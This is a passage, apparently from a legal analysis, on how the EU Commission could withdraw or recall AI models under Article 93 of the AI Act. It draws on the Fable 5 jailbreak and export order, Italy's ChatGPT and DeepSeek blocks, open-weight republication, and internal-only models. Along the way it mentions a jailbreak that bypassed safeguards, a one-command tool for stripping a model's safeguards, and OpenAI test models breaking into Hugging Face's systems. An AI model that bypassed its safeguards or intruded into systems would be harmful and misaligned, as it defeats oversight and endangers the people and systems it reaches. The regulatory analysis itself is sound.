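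A switch like this keeps a product running but changes how it behaves. The software company may have tested its hospital tool on thousands of letters written by one model, and those tests reveal little about the letters another model writes. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check, before sending work to a substitute model, whether it needed new validation or legal review.

A provider can also redirect only some requests. According to AWS, even at launch Fable 5 passed harmful prompts about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and health to Opus 4.8, and customers paid the older model's lower price for those answers. Under Article 93, this looks more like mitigation than withdrawal, because customers can still use the new model, except for the tasks where it is most dangerous.

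### What is left, and why withdrawal is also recall

A provider that switches off a model keeps the weights and can restore access by again accepting requests that use the model's name. Some customers have fine-tuned versions, which often consist of a small set of extra weights that are useless without the original. These versions are usually stored on the provider's or cloud company's servers under their own names, so the provider has to block them separately. The customer keeps its training data but can't take the fine-tuned model elsewhere.

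Stored conversations can help investigators find out whether anyone exploited a flaw in a model. According to GitHub's launch notice, Anthropic kept Fable 5's prompts and outputs for up to 30 days to detect misuse, then deleted them. On that schedule, Anthropic would have deleted the last records from before the shutdown by about 12 July, leaving investigators little time to examine them. When the Commission requests a withdrawal, it could also ask the provider to preserve such records, although data protection law would limit what the provider may keep and for how long.

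If no customer holds a copy of a model, rejecting API requests that name it both withdraws and recalls it. Willison, an existing customer, lost access at the same moment the model became unavailable to new customers. A provider could close a model to new customers and leave existing ones connected, but it would have to build that exception. GitHub made a similar exception in July 2026, when it announced that it would retire several models. It kept Claude Sonnet 4.6 for individual subscribers on annual plans and removed it for others.

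Retirements also give customers time to prepare. GitHub gave a month's notice and suggested a replacement for each model. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* lists an end date no earlier than June 2027 and a legacy period of at least six months, but Anthropic switched the model off three days after its launch.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released both models on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5, the public version, had safeguards that blocked most cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic supplied it only to vetted partners for defensive work.

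Amazon researchers soon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. At least five other companies called the administration, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

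Accounts of the next day differ. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. An official said the administration had already spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull Fable 5. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, claimed that the company had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

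At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Under export control law, which normally governs what American companies may send abroad, the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any "foreign person", anywhere in the world, access to either model. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, adds that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

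The order did not cover American citizens or lawful permanent residents, but they lost access too, because Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. For example, an American student and a French student on a visa who share a Boston flat would have the same IP address and perhaps the same bank, but only the American could lawfully use Fable 5.

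The Commerce Department did not announce the order, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted soon afterwards that the government had not disclosed it. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, but the government's evidence remains secret. Many of the other details come from Anthropic, a party to the dispute.

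### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

Karen Freifeld of Reuters reported that Lutnick's letter cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain or use the models. Bloomberg found that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Both reports can be right, because Lutnick named a danger that export law recognises but did not explain how these two models created it.

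The government gave other reasons in public. Sacks said the jailbreak gave users a working "cyber weapon". A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by pausing access. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told Congress that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. According to S&P Global (2026), he also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed it.

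Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and harmless. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over such a jailbreak. It argued that nobody can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to other models would stop almost all new releases.

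After reviewing Amazon's report, Anthropic tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Fable 5 had also written code to exploit one of them, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same.

If those tests are right, the order did little to hinder attackers, who could use another model. Anthropic chose the tests, but it had some outside support. It showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, and she told Axios that the government's response was out of proportion. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. The government's best answer is that a small gap in the safeguards might have led to a larger one, and that the model behind them was far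 more dangerous than its rivals. Without the government's evidence, outsiders can't judge how likely that was.

The legal basis is also disputed. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that users who send a prompt and get an answer never receive the model's weights or code, so calling this an export is "a considerable stretch". Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions from 2009 to 2014 that treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. Rozenshtein, however, finds the legal framework at least plausible. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later.

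### How the models came back

Mythos 5 returned first. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that there were more than 100, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he could change the list at any time. The exemption also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, so no employer had to separate staff by nationality.

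The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. The classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and sent the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic admitted that it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Within days, some users complained that Fable 5 had become more restricted in coding and refused basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

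Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, to report significant jailbreaks and to provide computing power for official tests. Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*. It isn't clear which promises the government required before it would lift the order.

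Anthropic reports that experts at the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre examined both the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. That does not fit well with the government's account. Kessler had named the same centre when Congress asked who assessed the risks. Either its experts thought the old safeguards were strong but not strong enough for this model, or the decision did not depend mainly on their tests.

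### Lessons for a request under Article 93

Anthropic shut off the API 4 hours and 38 minutes after receiving Lutnick's letter. A provider that can act this quickly for the US government can do the same for the Commission, so it would struggle to argue that withdrawing a hosted model takes months of engineering. The legal steps would take longer, because a provider normally gets at least 10 working days to object before the Commission makes a request. Ten working days after Lutnick's letter, Anthropic already had permission to bring Mythos 5 back for its first approved customers.

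The case also shows how a restriction on some users can become a withdrawal for all. Lutnick's first letter restricted access based on a fact Anthropic did not know about its users, while his second named organisations that Anthropic could look up. The Commission should likewise define a restriction by information the provider already records, such as a customer's identity, billing country or type of contract. For example, restricting access to "only vetted hospitals on this list" would work much better than restricting it to "only people with medical training".

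An EU withdrawal should be easier to limit to the users it covers than the American order was, because the Commission would restrict access by market rather than by nationality. Axios reported that Anthropic already kept the models from foreign adversaries, so it could presumably block the EU too. But a provider with a very short deadline might find it safer to cut off all users first and work out exceptions later.

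The US government eventually accepted a new classifier and some promises, so the withdrawal gave time for a repair. The Commission would have less freedom than Lutnick to set conditions for a model's return that are unrelated to the danger. For example, a court could find that asking for computing power for government research went beyond what was necessary, because it has no obvious connection to a fault in one model.

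Anthropic's compliance is weak evidence of how a company would respond to the European Commission. Anthropic is American, was preparing to sell shares to the public, and faced criminal penalties for giving foreigners access without a licence. Under Article 93, it would face a fine it might be able to afford. The EU had no part in the decision that cut European customers off from both models, and Semafor reported that European officials were frustrated by their dependence on Washington.

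### Italy's blocks of ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy has used data protection law several times to try to stop an AI service in the country. On 30 March 2023 its data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data through ChatGPT. The Garante objected that OpenAI had no proper legal basis for training on personal data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked visitors from Italy within about a day. It restored access on 28 April, after adding an age check, clearer privacy information and a form for opting out of training on personal data.

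Italians quickly looked for ways around the block. The easiest was a VPN, which routes a connection through another country so that the user appears to be there. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared Italy with other European countries and found a significant rise in Google searches for such tools and in the use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. Neither increase measures how many people reached ChatGPT. The economists also found that Italian programmers' output on GitHub halved for two working days and then recovered, which is consistent with many of them regaining access. But their later paper, with a larger sample, found mixed effects, including a short-term gain for less experienced programmers, so the recovery is weak evidence that programmers got around the block.

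People in Italy could also use OpenAI's models without hiding their location, because OpenAI had blocked only its own product. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model, continued to work there, and an Italian developer launched PizzaGPT, a simple chatbot that sent questions to OpenAI through the API. A withdrawal under Article 93 applies to the model, so it would avoid this gap if OpenAI also cut off API customers and resellers.

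The Garante had less success with DeepSeek. In late January 2025 it questioned the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek about the data their chatbot collected. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but according to press reports the website still opened and people who had installed the app could often keep using it. DeepSeek had also published the weights of its R1 model on 20 January, so other companies could offer the model from their own servers.

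Users can therefore get around country blocks, although usually with some effort. A determined attacker will use a VPN, but a hospital probably won't, because it has contracts, auditors and a legal department. If the danger comes from ordinary use, as with bad medical advice, an imperfect block may still prevent most of the harm. It would do much less against a model that helps skilled hackers, who are best able to get around it and can attack the EU from anywhere.

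### A provider that ignores the request

A provider can comply with a European regulator without having an office in the EU, but it needs a reason to, such as wanting to keep its European customers. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when it obeyed the Garante in 2023. Even DeepSeek later offered commitments to Italy's competition authority, which had investigated whether the company warned users that its answers could be false.

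A provider outside the EU might sell API access to European customers and ignore the Commission. The AI Act still applies to it if it places its model on the EU market. The provider might argue that its website is open to the whole world and not aimed at Europe, but prices in euros, an Italian version of the site or contracts with EU companies would undermine that argument.

The provider should also have appointed a representative in the EU under Article 54. The representative must keep documents and cooperate with the AI Office, and must resign if it considers that the provider is breaking the Act. But Article 101 puts fines on providers, not on their representatives, so a representative gives the Commission a contact but no assets to seize. A provider that ignores the Commission may not have appointed a representative either.

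The Commission can still fine the provider. Under the EU treaties, national courts will enforce the fine against property in the EU, which might include money that European customers owe the provider. Courts outside the EU rarely enforce another government's regulatory fines. For example, fines have achieved little against Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company. The Italian, Greek and French data protection authorities each fined it €20 million in 2022. The French authority added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not shown that it had complied, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview maintains that EU law does not apply to it.

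The next option is to approach companies that the EU can reach, but Article 93 gives the Commission no power over them. The Act's duties for importers and distributors cover only AI systems, so a cloud company that resells a bare model is neither an importer nor a distributor under the Act. The provider's own chatbot is easier to act against because it is an AI system. If a product poses a serious risk and no other measure would work, the Market Surveillance Regulation lets authorities require online service providers to restrict access to the website that offers it.

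The Commission could also try to act through app stores. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the DSA, because DeepSeek had not complied with her request to stop sending German users' data to China. Apple and Google then had to review the report and decide for themselves whether to remove the app. The commissioner could point to a breach of data protection law. To use the same route, the Commission would need to show that the app itself was illegal, and a provider's refusal to withdraw the model inside it might not be enough.

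None of this affects the software company whose hospital tool calls the model through the API, since the company uses neither the chatbot nor an app store. The Act does not forbid it to keep buying from a provider that has ignored a request. A national authority could act against the tool only if the tool itself was dangerous or broke the rules.

The Commission would find enforcement easier if the original provider clearly excluded the EU from its market and another company built the model into a product sold there. The second company would count as the model's provider, so the Commission could send it an Article 93 request and, if it was based in the EU, collect a fine through the local courts.

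## Recalling a model whose weights are public

Anthropic could take Fable 5 offline in less than five hours because only Anthropic and its cloud partners held the weights. A provider that has published a model's weights cannot take the model offline this way. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, states the usual conclusion that nobody can recall an open model after people have downloaded it. This conclusion rests on the premises that nobody can trace the copies, that the provider has no technical control over them, and that anyone with a copy can publish it again.

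The premises are mostly true, but the conclusion also depends on the assumption that a recall fails unless it reaches every copy. EU product law has no such requirement, because it defines a recall by its aim. If a company gets back half of a batch of faulty chargers, it still prevents about half of the fires. Models are harder because one surviving copy can be copied a million times, so the effect of a recall also depends on how easily people can find the surviving copies and how many people can run them.

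### Tracing the copies

A site that hosts a public model can log each download but not what happens to the file afterwards, such as whether a company copies it to fifty servers or a student passes it on by USB stick. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that these models are often modified and redistributed in many stages, often in different countries, which makes their spread hard to follow even for researchers.

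Public copies are easier to find than copies on private servers, which a hosting site cannot search. The site can compute a hash of each file it hosts, a short code that is the same for every exact copy, and search for matches. Compressing or fine-tuning the model changes the hash, but uploaders usually name the original model on the page because they want people to find their version. A search by name therefore catches many versions that a search by hash would miss.

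A provider can also collect names in advance by requiring people to apply to download the model. The Commission's guidelines accept user verification even for free and open-source models, provided it doesn't unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. But the provider then knows only who got the model directly from it, not who received copies from those people.

### Control after the download

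Anyone who holds a model's weights can run it without contacting the developer, and can leave out any filters the developer published with it. A provider that finds a flaw can publish a corrected version, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that the fix works only for users who choose to install it.

However, running a very large model takes powerful hardware as well as the file. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in November 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. 问舟 (2026), writing for the Chinese technology site ITHome, puts the weights at about 1.4 terabytes even after heavy compression, far too much for a home computer's graphics card. Most people who use such a model will probably do so through a company that runs it for them, and that company can switch off its copy even though the provider can't.

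A determined criminal group could rent the servers needed to run the largest open models. Tse and colleagues expect the danger from these models to come mainly from such well-resourced groups, because using them takes so much computing power and expertise. Many small models, by contrast, run on an ordinary laptop, where people can use them without going through a company.

### Copies that outlived their removal

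In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and gave the weights only to researchers who applied. On 3 March an anonymous user posted them on the message board 4chan as a torrent, a way of sharing files in which downloaders send pieces to one another. No central site held the files, so Meta had no host to ask to remove them. It used a copyright notice to get a download tool removed from GitHub. A week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released software that could run the smaller versions on a laptop. In July, Meta let almost anyone download the next generation, Llama 2.

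The withdrawal of WizardLM-2 is closer to a real recall. In April 2024 a Microsoft team published the model and took it down within about a day, saying they had forgotten to test it for toxic output. A regulator could hardly hope for a faster withdrawal, but other people had already downloaded the model and soon posted their own copies, as its open-source licence allowed.

The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 had been public for much longer. The company Runway published it in October 2022. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford found images of child sexual abuse in the dataset used to train it. They recommended that, where feasible, models based on version 1.5 no longer be distributed without safeguards. In August 2024, Runway deleted its copy from Hugging Face, the main site for publishing models, without explanation. Programs that fetched the model from Runway's page stopped working.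 Another copy soon appeared under almost the same name, and developers could repair their programs by changing one line.

These three cases support the premise about republication, but they show little about how many people stopped using a model because its official page was gone. The best recent measurements are in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026), which examined models whose safeguards had been deliberately removed. It found 3,471 such models on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026. Other users had repackaged each one 2.4 times on average, mostly into compressed versions that run on ordinary hardware. 10a Labs concludes that deleting one page does not remove the model, because other copies remain.

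The same data also give some support for removals by hosting sites. Three accounts made 52% of the 8,164 compressed copies. One of them, which made 936 copies, is no longer on Hugging Face, and neither are its models. 10a Labs also looked at 1,643 applications built on uncensored models. The instructions for 43% of them mentioned Ollama, a program and library for running models locally, while 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. Developers evidently prefer whatever is easiest to install. If Ollama and Hugging Face both removed a model, copies would survive, but probably far fewer people would build on it.

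That fits the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which accepts that nobody can roll back every copy but considers removal by hosting sites a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. Motivated ones can still find a copy elsewhere.

### What a provider can still do

If the Commission requested the recall of a published model, the provider could start with what it controls. It could delete its official download pages, switch off its own API and apps in the EU, and stop publishing new versions. Ending updates would reduce use only gradually, because existing copies would run as well as before, but users tend to move to newer models within a year or two. It could even be counterproductive if the next version would have fixed the danger.

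The provider would also have to tell people about the recall. It can't write to everyone who has a copy, but it can post a notice where the download used to be and contact the companies that redistribute the model, of which there may be several. For example, the computer maker Dell runs a catalogue with Hugging Face that offers K3.1 Pro's predecessor for customers' own servers. The catalogue page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, also links to ModelScope, a Chinese hosting site.

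A warning gives businesses a reason to stop using a recalled model. Suppose the software company behind the hospital tool runs an open model on the hospital's own servers. If the provider recalls the model and the company ignores the notice, the company will struggle to claim it didn't know about the problem when a discharge letter written by the tool harms someone. Under the EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, courts must consider a product's recall when they decide whether it was defective. They might well give weight to the recall of its main component too, which here is the model.

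Changing the licence helps less. New terms can bind people who download the model later, but many open-source licences are irrevocable, so earlier users keep their rights. Some providers write their own licences and could reserve a right to end them after a recall. Even then, they might have to sue users one by one, and it isn't settled whether copyright protects model weights.

The licence also affects what a provider can demand from hosting sites. Meta had never given the public permission to share LLaMA, so it could send copyright notices. A provider that has given that permission, as the Microsoft team had for WizardLM-2, can only ask sites to remove the model.

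Hosting sites may agree to remove a recalled model voluntarily. In 2022 Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from an extremist section of 4chan, without an order from a regulator. The Commission could also ask a site to remove a model, but Article 93 gives it no power over hosting sites. Under the DSA, a site must act against illegal files once it knows about them, or it may become liable for them. But the site could argue that a recalled model isn't an illegal file, because the AI Act doesn't prohibit users from sharing it.

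### Modifiers who become providers

Someone who reposts a model has not developed it, so the Commission can't treat them as its provider. Someone who modifies the model might count as a provider under the one-third computation test, which the Commission's guidelines use as a rough sign of a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

An outsider often doesn't know how much computation was used to train the original model. For a model with systemic risk, the guidelines then use a third of the 10^25 FLOP threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second in real training runs, so a modification of that size would take about 2.3 million chip-hours and cost around $5 million at $2 per chip-hour.

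Removing a model's safeguards takes almost no compute by comparison. A tool called Heretic, released in late 2025, does it with a single command. 10a Labs found that people produced about 89 uncensored models per month before Heretic's release and about 338 per month afterwards. Nobody who used it this way would come close to the threshold.

The Commission could argue that computation is only an indication and that the real test is the change in risk. A developer who uses little computation to turn an open model into a specialist hacking tool has clearly changed its systemic risk. But a small developer could reasonably object to a request that contradicts the Commission's own guidelines. The guidelines also measure each modification separately. If ten people each made a modest change to the previous person's version, the result could differ greatly from the original without any of them becoming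 a provider.

The test does cover large companies that continue training an open model. If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified version does too, because the original provider could not have foreseen how such a large change would affect the risk. The new provider must then notify the Commission, which could send it a separate Article 93 request. That would be worth doing if the new provider supplied the modified model to thousands of EU customers from its own servers.

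Against anyone below the threshold, the Commission can use only the rules on AI systems, which cover products such as the hospital tool but not a hobbyist's download page that offers only weights.

### Why the open-source exemption stops at systemic risk

The open-source exemption applies only to models without systemic risk, and even for those it doesn't rule out a recall under Article 93. But it makes enforcement harder in practice, because the Commission may have no contact in the EU and no technical file to consult.

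In the Act's preamble, lawmakers gave two reasons for the exemption. Open models contribute to research and growth, and publishing a model's weights, architecture and instructions already provides much of the transparency the documentation is meant to provide.

The argument from transparency is weaker for a model with systemic risk. The weights don't show how the provider tested for dangerous abilities, what it found or which safeguards it considered. An expert could run new tests, but the AI Office would need the original results to judge whether the provider had met its duties. Publishing the weights also removes some of the usual protections, because the provider can no longer watch for misuse or block a customer. It would be odd if a provider could avoid scrutiny of a dangerous model by releasing it in the form that is hardest to control.

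K3.1 Pro probably falls under the stricter rules. According to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), it uses about 104 billion of its parameters at a time. Training computation is usually estimated at six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or part of a word in the training data), so the model would pass 10^25 FLOP at around 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot trained Kimi K2, a smaller model, on 15.5 trillion tokens in 2025, and K3.1 Pro also had a great deal of extra training. If the total fell slightly short of 10^25 FLOP, the Commission could still designate the model because of its capabilities.

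Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* has its own licence, according to its Hugging Face page. Lawyers could argue about whether that licence counts as free and open-source, but the answer wouldn't matter for a model with systemic risk.

### The case for acting before release

If a recall can recover so little, regulators and developers should act before the weights are public. The Act's preamble calls early notification especially valuable for models that a provider plans to release as open source, because enforcement may be harder afterwards.

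Tse and colleagues make the argument in terms of safety margins. A company that hosts its model can tolerate somewhat more dangerous capabilities because its filters and access controls reduce the risk. A developer that publishes the weights loses those controls, so a lower level of capability should trigger its safety checks. Z.AI co-wrote the framework even though it publishes large open models and would be burdened by the stricter limits.

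Developers have a few ways to act early:

- They can test the worst case. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it fine-tuned a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and found that the result stayed below its own threshold for high risk. An ordinary test of the finished model would miss what an attacker could add.
- They can leave dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models without texts relevant to biological weapons. The models resisted later fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of such material, far more than earlier safeguards had withstood. They could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in a prompt.
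- They can offer the model through an API first and publish the weights later, which gives outsiders time to find problems while the developer can still switch the model off.

None of these methods is fully reliable. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* called filtering promising but said technical protections for open models were still immature.

Defenders of open release reply that a model should be judged by its marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond what people can already do with existing models, search engines and textbooks. They argue that if an equally capable model is already public, blocking the next one deprives its users of some benefit and barely slows an attacker.

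This reply is strong for a single release but weaker when developers apply it repeatedly. If each new model can be slightly more dangerous than the last, open models could reach almost any level of capability in small steps. The choice of comparison also matters, because a hosted model with the same capabilities is less useful to attackers when its provider can refuse requests and close accounts.

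The other reply is that open models have benefits. Tse and colleagues list independent audits, research that needs direct access to the weights, adaptation to less widely spoken languages and less dependence on a few large companies. Defenders can also search their own software for flaws without sending it to an outside company. These benefits are real but vary from case to case. The hospital needs a model it can run on its own servers, but it doesn't need the newest model or one that is good at writing exploits. A short delay to the most capable releases would do the hospital little harm. It would do more harm to a safety researcher who studies the newest models, or to a European start-up that competes by adapting them.

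### Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 and 5 November

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026. According to the *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company made the model available in its apps and API that day and promised to release the weights by 4 November. It released them by that date.

During development, Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws without being deliberately trained to do so. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how the company traced this to security material in two later stages of training and removed that material for the open release. Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had to find a way to run arbitrary code on the target. The released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with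 the security material. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, Constantin reports.

So the filtering worked, but modestly. Moonshot also started from K3, which it had not built for this purpose, and removed material only from later training. O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the beginning, so their results don't show that Moonshot's cuts would survive an attacker's fine-tuning. Moonshot stated a more limited aim, that its open weights should not "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

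There is no public sign that the Commission considered a request to Moonshot. But suppose the AI Office had tested the model through the API in late October, found that it could break into widely used hospital software, and concluded that Moonshot had failed to address the risk. Suppose also that Moonshot, which is based in Beijing, had been willing to comply. The date of the request would then have made a large difference.

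| | Request on 3 November | Request on 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of K3.1 Pro | Moonshot does not publish them. | Moonshot deletes its own download pages. Others keep their copies. |
| Moonshot's apps and API | Moonshot can leave them on, limit them or switch them off in the EU. | The same. |
| Services run by other companies | They never receive the weights, except any partners with early access. | They can keep running the model unless they choose to stop. |
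| Modified versions | Only Moonshot can make them or allow them. | Anyone with a copy can make them, usually without becoming a provider. |
| Weights of Kimi K3 | Public since July. | Public since July. |

On 3 November, the Commission could have requested a restriction that stopped the publication of K3.1 Pro's weights but left the model available through the API, so it would not have needed to remove the model from the market. Customers would have kept their service, and Moonshot could have continued blocking suspicious users while it repaired the model. The model was probably already on the EU market because the API was open to customers, so the Commission would not have had to argue about whether Article 93 covers an unreleased model.

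The procedure is a bigger obstacle. If the Commission had written to Moonshot on the day of the announcement, the usual 10 working days for objections would have ended on 6 November, two days after the weights came out. To send a request by 3 November, the Commission would have needed to start earlier or show that the case was too urgent to hear Moonshot first. The imminent release would have been a good argument for urgency, since a hearing after the release would come too late to matter.

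Moonshot could also have offered to block only downloads from the EU, which appears to comply with Article 93 because the article concerns supply on the EU market. But someone outside Europe could have downloaded the weights and posted them on a site that Europeans can use, perhaps within hours. The Commission would have had to argue that only withholding the weights worldwide would effectively restrict supply in the EU. A court might find that this went too far, because it would let the Commission decide what people in Brazil or Japan can download.

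Even full cooperation would have left K3 in circulation. Its weights had been public since 27 July, when Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, recorded their size as 1.56 terabytes. K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training, and the two probably count as the same model under the Commission's guidelines. A recall request that named only "the model" could therefore have covered weights that people had been copying for 99 days. The Commission would have done better to name only K3.1 Pro. K3 was much weaker at hacking than K3.1 Pro by Moonshot's figures, and The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that K3 was also far behind the leading models in a British government test.

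By 5 November the weights had been public for about a day. If they were about the size of K3's, a data centre with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could have downloaded them in three and a half hours. A home user with a tenth of that speed would have needed 35 hours, so might not have finished. The Hugging Face page also had a button for copying the files into a user's own storage on the site. Hugging Face could have found and deleted those copies, but not the ones on companies' own machines.

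A recall on that date would still have kept the model from some people, because most of those who would eventually want it had not yet downloaded it. If Hugging Face and ModelScope had agreed to remove every version, a small company looking for a model the following week would probably have chosen another one. Few businesses had built anything on the model by then, whereas the same request in May 2027 would disrupt far more users and recover a smaller share of the copies.

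A late recall would affect skilled attackers least, and they are the main concern with a model that is good at hacking. They could also have used DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model that, by Moonshot's own count, solved 85.7% of the same tasks, slightly more than K3.1 Pro. If that figure is right, even a perfectly timed request to Moonshot alone would have done little to protect the hospitals. The Commission would have needed to act against both models or explain why K3.1 Pro was more dangerous than its score suggests.

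After 4 November, the Commission might have achieved more by instead asking Moonshot to use K3.1 Pro to search the affected hospital software for flaws and report them privately to its makers. If the Commission had carried out a formal evaluation, it could have requested this as mitigation under Article 93. Hospitals that installed the resulting fixes would be safer from every copy of the model, and from other models that could find the same flaws.

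## Models used only inside the company

Moonshot's API was on the market, so the Commission could restrict it, but companies also run models that no customer has ever used. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it in 2023, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*. The same work cites an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that the best internal models of early 2026 were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones.

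The Commission can use Article 93 on a model used only inside the company only if the AI Act applies to that model. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, published on the legal site Lawfare, Andrš (2026) warns companies not to assume that a model escapes the Act because it stays in-house. Such models can cause harm before anyone sells them. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role (cited in Andrš, 2026).

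### Internal use in the text of the Act

Article 2 applies the Act to companies that place AI systems on the EU market or put them into service, and putting into service includes a company's own use. For models, the article mentions only placing on the market. If OpenAI's staff in Dublin wrote code with an in-house assistant, the Act could apply to the assistant as an AI system, but it is debatable whether it would apply to the underlying model.

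Much of that argument concerns recital 97, which Mishcon de Reya and ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems* reproduce. The relevant points are:

- A provider's duties for a model begin once it places the model on the market.
- If a provider builds its own model into its own AI system and then markets that system or puts it into service, the model counts as placed on the market.
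- The duties do not apply to a company's own model in purely internal processes, provided these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.
- Models with systemic risk should "always be subject to the relevant obligations".
- The definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used only for research, development and prototyping before their release.

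A company's most powerful unreleased model could fall under both the rule on systemic risk and the exclusion for research. The Commission's 2024 Q&A favours applying the rule on systemic risk. The company could argue that the research exclusion takes the model outside the definition of a general-purpose model, so it cannot be a general-purpose model with systemic risk.

### The case for covering internal models

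The most persuasive argument in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* rests on the recital's rule about a provider's own systems. A model can do little useful work as a file of weights. Staff need an interface, and an agent needs access to code, computing power and permission to act. Once the company adds these, it has an AI system. When staff in the EU start using the system, the company puts it into service, and the recital then treats the model as placed on the market. The Act would therefore cover all but a few of the models that do real work, though not a bare model on a server.

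A broader argument is that a company could make a model available to itself, because the definition of making available includes the phrase "in the course of a commercial activity". The Commission's guide to EU product rules takes commercial activity to mean supplying goods in a business-related context, and a 2023 regulation on deforestation extends similar wording to goods that a company uses in its own business. But this reading would make placing on the market and putting into service mean almost the same thing, although lawmakers distinguished them in a single sentence.

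Excluding internal general-purpose models would also be odd, because the Act would still apply to a company's narrow in-house tools, which are usually less capable and less dangerous.

The Commission may not need any of these arguments if the internal model is a version of one already on sale. If OpenAI's research model came from the same pre-training run as a commercial one, the Commission could argue that it was already on the market. If it came from a new run, the dispute about internal use would remain. The AI Office should therefore ask about a model's training history early in any inquiry.

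It is also easier to argue that the Commission's powers cover a model the company plans to release than one it intends to keep internal. The provider may have to notify the Commission of a planned release model before training ends. Signatories of the Code of Practice also promise to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and to continue development only if they find the risks acceptable. These duties suggest that lawmakers and the Commission expected supervision to begin before release, but they are weaker evidence that it extends to a model that will never be released.

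### The case against

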